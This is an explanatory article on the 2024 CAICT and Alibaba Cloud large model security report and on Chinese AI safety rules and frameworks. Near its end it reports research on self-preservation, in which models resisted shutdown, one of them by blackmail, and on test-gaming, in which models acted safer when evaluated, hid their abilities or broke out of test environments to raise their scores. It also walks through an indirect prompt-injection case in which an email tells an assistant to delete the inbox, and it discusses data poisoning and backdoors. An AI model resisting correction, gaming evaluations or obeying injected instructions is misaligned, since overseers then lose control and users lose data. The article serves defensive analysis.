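# The 2024 Large Model Security Report by CAICT and Alibaba Cloud, and Its Four Layers of AI Risk

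## CAICT and the Chinese rules in force when the report was written

*大模型安全研究报告* (English title: *Foundation Model Safety Research Report*), published in 2024 by Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, is a Chinese industry report on what can go wrong with large AI models and what their builders can do about it. Alibaba Cloud is the Alibaba group's cloud computing company, and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), is a state research institute. The report sorts risks by the part of the system where they arise: training data, algorithm and model, system platform, or business application. Chinese regulators had mostly sorted the risks of generative AI by what a model's output contains, so engineers still had to work out where bad output came from.

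A large model (大模型) is a neural network that developers first train on a huge, mostly unlabelled body of data and then tune, so that one model can handle many tasks. Older "small" models learned one task from examples that people had labelled. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT date the change to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. They concentrate on general-purpose models because banks, hospitals and transport companies build their own versions on them, and a weakness in the base model affects those versions. The closest English term is "foundation model", which TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, defines in much the same way in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

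A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named classes by a stated principle. People use one to check that a test or a rule has no obvious gaps, and to decide who has to fix what. The choice of principle matters because it can change how the same event is classified. If a chatbot gives out a stranger's phone number, that is a privacy violation in a taxonomy based on harms. In one based on system parts, it may be a training data problem or a plug-in problem, depending on where the number came from. In one based on intent, the class depends on whether somebody tricked the model into giving out the number.

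An English title is a poor guide to what a Chinese document on anquan (安全) covers, because the word means both safety and security. In English, "safety" usually refers to accidents and unforeseen failures, and "security" to protection against people who attack or abuse a system. TC260's document has "security" in its own English title, but CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, chose "safety" because it judged that the text mainly concerns accidents rather than sabotage. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT also used "safety" in their report's English title, although a good part of the report is about attackers. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) gave the new name in English when it reported the change. In Chinese, both names would be 人工智能安全研究所.

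### What CAICT is

CAICT sits directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In its 2021 service brochure, *产品服务导册*, CAICT describes itself as a national think tank and a platform for industrial innovation, and offers policy support, consulting, testing and certification to governments and companies. According to the brochure, CAICT had since 2013 taken the lead in helping the state draft 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry-level ones.

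Outside observers had noted this mix of roles by 2018. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a Stanford University reference work, describes the institute's experts as advising industry on standards and technical trials. New America's *Profile* (2018) carries the same text under a subtitle that credits CAICT with "significant regulatory roles".

CAICT's reports are not binding. In the foreword to the 2024 report, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT offer their frameworks as a useful reference for others, and a company that ignores them breaks no rule. But CAICT helps a ministry draft its documents and also tests companies' products, so it has more chances than an ordinary think tank to get its categories into use. This is an inference from CAICT's functions, not evidence that any regulator adopted the four layers.

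CAICT had worked on AI risk for some years before drafting began on its report with Alibaba Cloud in February 2024. In the foreword to its 2026 report, CAICT names four earlier works as groundwork, and the report with Alibaba Cloud is not among them. CAICT draws on a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI (可信人工智能白皮书) and a 2024 governance blue book for general governance requirements, and on a 2022 AI security framework (人工智能安全框架) and a 2024 risk governance report for the problems that companies face in practice.

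### The Interim Measures of 2023

Ministries made the binding rules, rather than institutes like CAICT. Seven central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is listed first among them, and CAICT's parent, MIIT, appears further down. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the measures as the country's first departmental rules on the supply and use of generative AI.

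The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a university or company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public. If a service provided from abroad to the mainland breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against it.

Article 4 is the core. Its five items cover:

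- "Core Socialist Values", with a ban on content such as incitement to subvert the state
- discrimination
- intellectual property and fair competition
- other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- transparency, accuracy and reliability

Article 7 requires a provider to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of its training data. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so it is liable for a model's illegal output roughly as a publisher would be. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model (by further training, for instance), and report to the authorities. The provider must also label generated images and video, handle complaints, and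 explain its training data to inspectors who ask.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains how this works in practice. For large model filing, which is separate from algorithm filing, the provider applies to the provincial internet regulator. The regulator passes the application up to the CAC, which publishes the number of each approved filing. A company that only calls someone else's filed model, for example through a programming interface, registers instead.

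### TC260's 31 risks and how providers test for them

The Measures require an assessment but do not specify how to do one. TC260 supplied the method in its *Basic Safety Requirements* on 29 February 2024, the month work on the CAICT report began. The Requirements are not strictly binding, though they often appear in lists of China's binding AI rules. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre, Jia classes them as a technical document without mandatory force, whose effect depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. The name Jia Kai is also on the list of main drafters, so this is probably close to an insider's view.

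The document's wording makes it seem stricter than its formal status suggests. TC260 uses "must" and "shall" when addressing providers, and tells them to assess themselves by its methods when they file and to submit the report. It also offers the document to regulators as a standard for assessment. A company that needs a filing number therefore has good reason to comply, even if the document's formal status doesn't require it.

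Appendix A lists the 31 risks, which concern the content of training data and model answers. Their five classes follow the five items of Article 4 almost one for one.

| Class in Appendix A | Number of risks | Examples | Item of Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false and harmful information | 1 |
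| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 2 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 3 |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 4 |
| A.5 Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content of no help to the user | 5 |

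Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (here, mainly the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4). It must repeat the check on the data it collects, then filter all of it and test the result in two ways. People read at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be clean, and software scans at least 10% of the whole data set, of which at least 98% must be clean.

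To test the finished model, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Each risk in A.1 and A.2 gets at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20, which suggests that the drafters gave A.1 and A.2 priority. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions and checks the answers by hand, by keyword and with a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). By each method, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model tested on 1,000 questions could give 100 bad answers and still pass.

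A separate test covers refusals. The model must refuse 95% of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it ought to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" (people whom the state honours for dying in its cause), so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question.

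TC260 also requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords that is updated weekly, safety training for the people who label data, and an assessment report signed by the company's legal representative and two other responsible managers. A provider that builds on another company's base model must choose one that has been through filing. The grading is looser than the thresholds suggest. Each provision is marked "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and a provider that fails some of them is judged to partially meet the requirements. Jia lists what regulators should do with such results as an open question.

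In the general provisions, TC260 tells providers to watch for long-term risks from AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and from AI that helps people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. These are not among the 31 risks, and TC260 sets no question bank or pass rate for them.

### The national standard that followed

A draft national standard on the same subject came out in May 2024, while CAICT and its partners were working on the report. The draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), is by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), to which TC260 belongs. In a note on its translation, CSET judged that the draft dealt with some cybersecurity problems but mainly aimed to stop AI systems from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

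The final version, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not compulsory by itself either, though its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration. It keeps all 31 risks. Appendix A and the detailed test methods are now "for reference", but the main text still requires that 90% of sampled output be free of the 31 risks.

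Other changes tightened some rules and loosened others. SAMR and SAC added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and a set of rules for models that run on a user's own device. Test questions must now cover every language and every kind of content that a service handles. SAMR and SAC removed the duty to use a filed base model, the supply chain check on chips, and the clause on long-term risks, which TC260 covers in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. Keeping records of users' consent to training on their inputs is now recommended rather than required. In its note on the translation, CSET questioned how far the stricter parts could be enforced, since Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

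More specialised texts now accompany the standard. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, finalised in April 2025, covers training data in more depth, and another standard covers data labelling. In January 2026 TC260's secretariat released *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft guide to the secure use of AI applications. CAICT noted that month that the CAC had also published draft measures on AI companions.

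### Forbidden content and where to look for its cause

Alibaba Cloud, which wrote the 2024 report with CAICT, also helped draft TC260's requirements and the national standard. So did Baidu and Ant Group, which contributed to the report. CAICT is not listed as a drafter of either the requirements or the standard. The three companies therefore knew the regulators' list well, and the report does not try to replace it. For cleaning training data, the report uses the same official 11 types of illegal and 9 types of unhealthy online information as TC260. It then recommends keyword matching and language models for text, image recognition for pictures, and sandboxes (sealed environments where suspect code can run harmlessly) for software.

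Appendix A lists the leaked phone number only as an infringement of personal information rights. The 2024 report gives an engineer several possible causes to check. The number may have been in the training data, a faulty plug-in may have exposed it, or an attacker may have extracted it from the running service with a crafted prompt. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, retraining the model would not repair the plug-in.

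The split is less clean than this suggests. TC260 also requires audits of the software frameworks behind a model, separation of the training system from the live one, and monitoring for injection attacks. Its chapters run from training data to the model to safety measures, an order similar to CAICT's. But those chapters group the provider's duties. The 31 risks are listed in an appendix by type of content, so a flaw in a plug-in or machine learning framework is covered there only once it produces a bad answer.

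## The 2024 report and its four layers of risk

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's Security Research Institute wrote the core chapters together and edited the whole report. In the closing note, they name 31 other contributing organizations. Most are technology or security companies, such as Tencent, SenseTime and the security firms 360, Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS. The few exceptions include an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Later papers sometimes credit CAICT alone, which hides the role of companies that sell models, cloud services and security software.

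The report has no printed release date, but it probably came out between May and early October 2024. It discusses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the file number of a copy on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney points to 4 October 2024. No copy is known on CAICT's or Alibaba Cloud's site. SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 report on trustworthy large models, has a similar title and also lists Alibaba Cloud as a contributor. A different CAICT institute wrote that report with a different partner, so it is not an earlier edition.

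### From a life-cycle standard to 16 key risks

The report cites ISO/IEC 5338:2023, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, for its four layers. It divides a large model system into four parts, one for each layer. A life cycle consists of stages, and the report doesn't explain how it gets from stages to parts. The layers still roughly follow the order of work in building a system, from collecting data to serving users.

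The 2024 Large Model Security Report then grades the risks in each layer. Key risks are both likely and high in impact, and general risks are "the reverse". Its text describes all 16 key risks but names only a few general ones, including leaked training data, inadequate testing and unauthorised access. The report lists protective measures by layer, and the table pairs each risk with the measures that most directly address it.

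| Layer | Key risk | What it means | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Improper acquisition | Data taken without permission or by improper means | Collection rules, source records, user consent, contracts |
| Training data | Illegal or harmful content | Banned material, trade secrets or private data in the training set | Content and privacy scans |
| Training data | Data poisoning | An attacker plants or alters samples | Poisoning detection |
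| Training data | Low quality | Errors and noise | Training for data labellers, checks on their work |
| Training data | Lack of diversity | Data too narrow for real use | Diversity tests, altered or synthetic data |
| Algorithm and model | Weak robustness | Failure on rare situations or crafted inputs | Robustness tests, adversarial training, safer prompt design |
| Algorithm and model | Hallucination | Plausible but false answers | Document retrieval, fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, value alignment |
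| Algorithm and model | Bias and discrimination | Unfair judgements or discriminatory output | Bias tests, changes to training or to inputs |
| Algorithm and model | Poor explainability | Nobody can say in detail why the model gave a result | Analysis of inputs and of the model's internals |
| System platform | Flaws in machine learning frameworks | Bugs in software such as TensorFlow | Secure development, supply chain checks, patching |
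| System platform | Flaws in development tools | Bugs in tools such as LangChain, which connect models to other software | The same |
| System platform | Faulty system logic | Errors in permissions, data separation or business rules | Access control, penetration tests |
| System platform | Plugin risks | Add-ons that leak data or let in injected prompts | Input checks, minimal functions and permissions, human approval |
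| Business application | Illegal or harmful output | Content that threatens security, public safety or ethics | Input and output filters, labels on AI content |
| Business application | Data leakage | Attackers extract data, or users give away their own | Account security, privacy policy |
| Business application | Malicious use | Users apply the model to harmful ends | Monitoring of accounts and devices, user agreement |

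The methods a tester can use to detect data poisoning depend on access to the model. Without access, a tester can still compare suspect data with normal data. According to Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, other methods compare how the model trains on the two sets and how its neurons respond, but these need the developer's help. Poisoning can be cheap. 360's *大模型安全漏洞报告*, an undated security audit, cites research in which $60 was enough to poison 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public set of some 400 million captioned images. It also cites research in which as few as 100 poisoned samples could make a large model give malicious output on a range of tasks.

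In the model layer, the main remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and the model bases its answer on them. The system can search once before answering, several times during a complicated answer, or afterwards to correct what the model wrote. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT also recommend examples with written-out reasoning and, for models that lose track of the conversation, fine-tuning on long conversations. They also list training on human ratings, but warn that it depends on good ratings and can lead to "deceptive" alignment. They give no figures for how much any of these methods reduces errors, so a developer cannot use the report to choose between them.

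In the application layer, the usual defence against harmful output is to check both what the user types and what the model produces, using keyword lists and classification models. For sensitive topics that a service cannot avoid, staff write fixed answers, or the company trains a separate model to give safe ones. If a bad answer still comes out, CAICT and Alibaba Cloud want the service to offer a rewritten version instead of just ending the conversation. The 2024 Large Model Security Report gives less attention to data leakage. It describes attackers who extract training data from a running model, but none of its four application-layer measures directly addresses this. The closest remedy is a data-layer proposal for a set of malicious prompts to test how a model responds to attacks, including data theft.

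### What 360 found in the platform layer

The risks in the platform layer are largely ordinary software flaws. With help from its own security model, the company 360 audited open-source AI tools and found nearly 40 vulnerabilities. The list has 35 entries, 15 of them for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. The affected software includes llama.cpp, which runs language models efficiently on many kinds of hardware; Dify, a tool for building AI applications; and several Intel products.

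360's findings closely match the 2024 report. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT name LangChain, LlamaIndex and pandas-ai as examples of risky development tools, and 360 found flaws in LangChain and pandas-ai. The flaws in pandas-ai, which lets people query data in plain language, were database and command injection, both of which the report lists as typical. 360 was one of the report's 31 contributors, so its findings are not fully independent confirmation. But most of the flaws have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where outsiders can look them up.

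Many of the problems come from missing checks. A llama.cpp component that spreads a model's work over several machines did not properly check incoming data, so attackers could take over the whole cluster. AnythingLLM, a chatbot program, exposed the owner's keys to paid AI services without requiring a login. 360 also escaped from Dify's code sandbox. Ray's developers do not regard unauthenticated code execution as a flaw, because Ray, a distributed computing system, is designed to run code remotely. They expect users to keep it on an isolated network, but many don't, and 360 cites another team's finding that attacks on Ray were already common.

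The evidence for rating flaws as "likely" is weaker for the core frameworks than for development tools and systems that run on several machines. In its audit, 360 could still crash recent versions of TensorFlow and Paddle with badly formed data, but it considers most such bugs hard to exploit, because an attacker with the necessary control would usually have easier ways in. The developers may have left the bugs unfixed because extra checks slow down training. An audit of this kind shows that flaws exist but provides little evidence of how often anyone exploits them.

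### The framework around the risks

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT place the layers inside a framework with four levels: goals, properties, protected objects and measures. The goals for the four layers are trustworthy training data, a reliable model, a stable platform and a controllable application. These goals expand on China's aim of making large models "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

The report places 13 properties below the goals, drawing on international and Chinese terminology standards: authenticity, diversity, accuracy, confidentiality, accountability, predictability, fairness, transparency, explainability, compliance, reliability, controllability and robustness. Authenticity and diversity apply only to training data. Controllability means that a person or another outside party can intervene in the model's operation. The report defines robustness as maintaining performance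 under any circumstances, a standard so strict that no existing model could meet it.

The four protected objects are the system, its data, its users and their behaviour. "Users" can be people, companies, accounts, software or network devices. "Behaviour" includes conversations with people and calls between the model and other systems. These definitions could therefore cover a model that acts through other programs, although the report is mainly about models that answer questions.

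### An email assistant with a hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to empty the inbox. The assistant treats this as a command and prepares to call the delete function of its mail plugin. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never prompts the model directly. 360 describes a real example from the 2024 Black Hat USA conference, where researchers demonstrated taking control of Microsoft's Copilot assistant through crafted emails and Office files.

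Among the risks in the training data layer, poisoning does not apply because nobody tampered with the data. Lack of diversity might apply if the model saw few attacks of this kind during training. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend building a labelled set of malicious prompts to test the model and make it more robust.

The risk in the model layer is weak robustness, because a crafted input has misled the model. The developer can train the model on examples of injected commands paired with the correct responses. The system can also mark off untrusted text with special symbols, or repeat the user's real request after it. The report presents these measures as ways to lower the chance of a successful attack. Poor explainability also makes it harder to find out afterwards why the model obeyed the injected command.

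The platform layer has the strongest remedies. Plugin developers should check free-form input for injected prompts before acting on it. They should also give a plugin only the functions and permissions it needs. An assistant that writes summaries doesn't need to delete email, and without a delete function the attack fails even if the model follows the injected prompt. If users do want the assistant to delete email, CAICT and Alibaba Cloud call for human approval of privileged operations, and they give deleting email as an example. Users could then refuse a deletion they never asked for, as long as they read the approval request before clicking.

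The application layer helps least against this attack. Its filters screen for illegal and harmful content, and an instruction to delete email is neither. Account monitoring detects fake devices and strange logins, but the account holder here is genuine. "Malicious use" also fits poorly, because the attacker is not a user of the service. If the hidden text had contained an instruction to forward the email instead, data leakage would apply, though the plugin would still be the best place to stop it.

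### Where the scheme holds up and where it doesn't

Prompt injection appears in three layers: as a failure of robustness in the model, as a plugin risk in the platform, and as a way to steal data in the application. Data leakage also appears in more than one layer. Private data in the training set is a key risk of the first layer, several platform flaws can cause leaks, and data leakage is itself a key risk of the application layer.

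There is a good defence of the overlap, even though a strict taxonomy would put each problem in one class. Different people usually own the layers. In the email case, only the training team can retrain the model, and restricting the plugin is up to its developer. If prompt injection were on only one team's list, the others could ignore it. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT do not make this argument or assign owners to the layers. The overlap does make the scheme bad for counting incidents, because two analysts could correctly file the same incident under different layers.

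The borders between layers are also partly a matter of convention. 360 uses three layers (model, framework and application) and puts plugins in the application layer, while the 2024 report puts them in the platform layer. 360 has no separate data layer, so it puts poisoning in the model layer. Some attacks have no obvious place among the 2024 report's 16 risks. For example, an attacker can swap a stored model file for one with a backdoor, without touching the training data. Some model files can also run code as soon as a program loads them, so 360 treats loading an untrusted model like running an untrusted program. The 2024 report mentions backdoors in its goal for the model layer but doesn't list them as a key risk.

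The grading is the weaker part of the scheme. It combines how likely a risk is with how much damage it would do, which gives four combinations. The report defines key risks as likely and severe, and general risks as "the reverse". Read literally, that covers only unlikely and mild risks, so risks that are unlikely but severe, or likely but mild, belong to neither class. If general risks are instead everything that isn't key, an unlikely catastrophe is in the same class as a trivial problem. This matters in practice. In their outlook, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT warn that faulty or hacked AI systems in the chemical and nuclear industries could damage soil, sea and air, but the list of 16 risks includes nothing of the kind. It also omits severe risks from the most capable models.

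The report also gives no scoring method. It describes a process of drafting, consultation and expert review, but provides no probabilities, damage estimates or thresholds. Poor explainability is also hard to rate by likelihood, because it is a constant feature of large neural networks and not an event. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues, 2026) describes existing ways of classifying and grading these risks as fragmented. It uses a more explicit method, rating risks high, medium or low with an adapted version of DREAD, a software security scoring scheme that considers points such as damage and ease of attack. These scores are still judgements, but other people can check and dispute them.

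### Large models as a defence

The rest of the report is about using large models to protect computer networks, data and online content. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT rate the maturity of 18 such uses from L1 to L4.

| Level | Uses of large models |
|---|---|
| L1 | Discovering vulnerabilities, tracing attacks, detecting unknown threats, planning recovery |
| L2 | Auditing code, managing security policies, detecting phishing, classifying data, checking text, images and video, and audio |
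| L3 | Threat intelligence, analysing alerts, inspecting network traffic, automated response, finding apps that misuse personal data |
| L4 | Writing incident reports, answering security questions |

The report does not define the levels. They seem to measure how widely companies offer a function more than how well it works. Question answering gets L4 because nearly every security model on the market includes it, and the report cites no error rates. Automated response gets L3, although the same chapter explains that models do not yet work with security tools accurately or quickly enough to make much difference at the response stage. Several contributors sell such products, and CAICT's own model, Zhiyu (智御), is the report's example for the L3 rating on apps and personal data. A buyer should therefore not treat the levels as test results.

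The L1 rating for vulnerability discovery has become outdated the fastest. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT placed this use at an early research stage because of false alarms, poor explanations and trouble adapting to new attack methods. The rating may have been slightly low even then, since 360 had found nearly 40 flaws with help from its own model, although people at 360 guided that work.

By October 2026 it was clearly out of date. That month the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let attackers run code on almost any server using it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found both flaws some weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*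 confirms that Wiz made its discoveries independently, so the result does not depend on one team or one lucky run. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranked the find among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

Such work can also be cheap. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of the same model to examine WordPress, the website software. The model found a flaw and turned it into full remote code execution in just over ten hours, for about $25.

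False alarms, one of the reasons for the L1 rating, are still a problem. In July 2026, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* described a successful automated search for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. The security firm warned that without strict rules for what counts as a real bug, an AI agent will confidently report many false ones. Calif was also cautious about its own success. According to Constantin, the firm used only generally available models and no special tools, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

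## How CAICT's classification changed from late 2024 to November 2026

TC260, the committee behind the list of 31 risks, released a much broader classification on 9 September 2024, around when the report on the four layers came out. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. Version 2.0 followed a year later. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version kept the overall structure but made the risk classes finer and added principles for grading them. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that Version 2.0 also introduced a class of derived risks, meaning wider effects on society. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in Version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source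 models and loss of control over AI.

The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, came out on 14 September 2026. It has a counterpart for each of the 2024 report's four layers, but groups the first three in a single class.

| Class in Framework 3.0 | Examples | Closest layer in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: model | Hallucination, injection attacks, unreliable safety mechanisms, unexpected behaviour | Algorithm and model |
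| Inherent: algorithm | Poor explainability, bias, weak robustness | Algorithm and model |
| Inherent: data | Improper content, unclear sources, poisoning, faulty synthetic data | Training data |
| Inherent: computing facilities and operating environment | Flaws in chips, frameworks and plugins; supply chain cut-offs | System platform |
| Application | Agents, robots, automated cyberattacks | Business application, in part |
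| Derived | Effects on society, the environment and ethics; escape from human control | None |

The overlap does not show that TC260 borrowed from CAICT and Alibaba Cloud, because data, model and software are an obvious way to divide an AI system. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that worked on the new version. Neither is CAICT, but the list is open-ended.

Framework 3.0's categories overlap, as the four layers do. The email with a hidden instruction is both an injection attack on the model and a hijacked goal in an agent's planning. If the assistant never needed the power to delete mail, it is also a case of excessive permissions. TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, while the 2024 report graded them by likelihood and impact. TC260 also counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which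 none of the 16 key risks covers.

### Causes, consequences and four steps

CAICT's Security Research Institute had worked on the four layers, but CAICT's own next classification came from its AI institute. That institute's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance published that December, separates inherent safety problems (内生安全) from derived ones (衍生安全).

Inherent problems lie in the data, the algorithm and model, the software, or the infrastructure. These categories are close to the first three layers, with the platform layer split into software and infrastructure. Derived problems are sorted by who is harmed. For people and organisations, the report's examples include a HK$200 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024. For the state and society, they include disinformation and lost jobs. For humanity as a whole, they include AI's energy consumption and its misuse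 for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

CAICT thus expanded the business application layer into a scale of harm. The scale covered weapons, which the 16 key risks had not. It also made the scheme less useful for finding faults, because knowing the size of the harm does little to help an engineer decide what to repair.

To deal with the risks, CAICT proposes four steps:

- **Governance.** A company sets up a risk team, writes rules, trains its staff and checks its suppliers.
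- **Identification.** It looks for problems in the technology and in its use. One team attacks the system, another defends it, and both continue to watch for new attacks after release.
- **Assessment.** It estimates the likelihood and the damage, for example with simulations, and compares the result with the level of risk it is willing to accept.
- **Response.** It avoids, reduces, insures against or accepts the risk, then checks what remains before deciding whether to deploy.

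The third step improves on the two grades of the 2024 report. A risk has high priority if it is far above the acceptable level, medium if it is about equal and low if it is far below. An unlikely catastrophe can now get high priority if the company judges it unacceptable. But CAICT again leaves a gap, because a risk moderately above the acceptable level is neither "far above" nor "about equal". CAICT also gives no numbers, and each company sets its own acceptable level.

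Unlike the report with Alibaba Cloud, this one also assigns technology providers responsibility for data, models, software and infrastructure, and application providers responsibility for monitoring the product in use.

### Sorting duties by stage

The January 2026 report extends the assignment of duties. CAICT calls the report's scheme "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and application. The scheme builds partly on the December 2024 report. CAICT thanks Alibaba and other companies for their help.

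| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set red lines and an acceptable level of risk; assess likely effects when a project starts | Screen data, align the model, test it for attacks, hallucination and deception |
| Deployment | Prefer local installation in fields such as finance and medicine; test before launch and keep updating | Secure the cloud, frameworks and code; add filters and limits on agents |
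| Application | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the state's assessment and filing; label AI content | Control access, add watermarks, verify identities, detect deepfakes, monitor for incidents |

Training data no longer has a level of its own, because collecting and cleaning data is now part of development. Most of the platform layer's work now falls under deployment, as does the strongest protection for the email assistant. CAICT cites the Watch Mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which pauses if the user leaves while the agent is working in an email or bank account, and asks for confirmation before important actions. The 2024 report recommended the same kind of human approval for plugins.

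Responsibilities are easier to assign by stage than by layer, but the person responsible at one stage cannot always fix the problem. A company that builds on another company's model usually can't see the model's training data or internal workings. According to CAICT, it can only add a knowledge base or guardrails afterwards, so risks inside the model remain. For companies that develop, deploy and use their own models, the three stages do not separate responsibilities at all.

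Chinese companies use similar divisions. The January 2026 report describes a China Mobile guide that sorts risks into infrastructure, service provision and service use. It also describes a China Unicom system that checks for risks in deployment, training, use and retirement. In finance, a proposed scheme combines four levels of AI autonomy with the risk of each task, which depends partly on whether the task involves customers' money. Under this scheme, a chatbot and a credit model could face different rules even if they ran on the same base model.

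CAICT sorts the problems into four groups, separately from the duties. The first two groups are the familiar ones, problems inside the model and problems that come from its use.

The third is organisation. AI safety often belongs to a single department with little influence over the rest of a large company. Existing data security rules may not cover where training data came from or how it was cleaned. CAICT also admits that it is hard to calculate how likely AI is to replace jobs or help with biological and chemical weapons. This is a serious problem for its own assessment step and for the 2024 report's grades, because both depend on likelihood.

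The fourth group concerns coordination across the industry, and covers problems that a company cannot solve within its own systems alone. Companies do not agree on how to test safety, so a buyer cannot compare results from different testers. Information about flaws and attacks is scattered among firms, and CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities in response. Labels on AI content often disappear when somebody compresses or edits a file on another platform.

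### Agents, emotional dependence and models that resist shutdown

By January 2026, CAICT was describing a shift from models that generate language to agents that carry out tasks. Some agent frameworks trust any request from the local machine without checking who sent it, so an attacker who reaches a tool can gain wider permissions. The same weakness affected Ollama, a program for running models privately. Companies running DeepSeek's models on it could leave a network port open with no login, allowing attackers to steal data or feed the system false information. These are the kind of platform flaws that 360 found in 2024, but they are more dangerous in agents because agents can act.

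Emotional dependence fits the old layers less well. CAICT describes users who withdraw from real relationships because a chatbot is designed to keep them talking. It cites an August 2025 lawsuit in which an American couple alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss harm that builds up over weeks. CAICT therefore suggests that services monitor how long people use them and how emotionally involved they become, and adjust the model's behaviour in response. This monitoring would require collecting very sensitive information about users.

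The evidence on resistance and deception comes mainly from foreign research. CAICT reports experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to prevent its shutdown in 84% of cases. Both results come from staged scenarios. They show what the models could do under those conditions, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

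Other research that CAICT cites found that models behaved more safely when they were being tested. The effect appeared in reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and in agents with memory. This is a bigger problem for the 2024 scheme than a risk missing from its list, because its remedies for the model layer include robustness and bias tests, which are much less useful if the model can recognise them.

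CAICT lists three responses, all from work outside China. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. They can also disguise a test as an ordinary task to reveal abilities the model hides, or monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. CAICT gives no success rates for these methods.

By September 2026, TC260's classification also included such behaviour. Framework 3.0 has a category of model risk called "unexpected behaviour", which covers models that refuse to shut down or hide their abilities. It also includes cases in which models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework lists loss of human control among the derived risks as well, so TC260 treats it as both a fault in a model and a danger to society.

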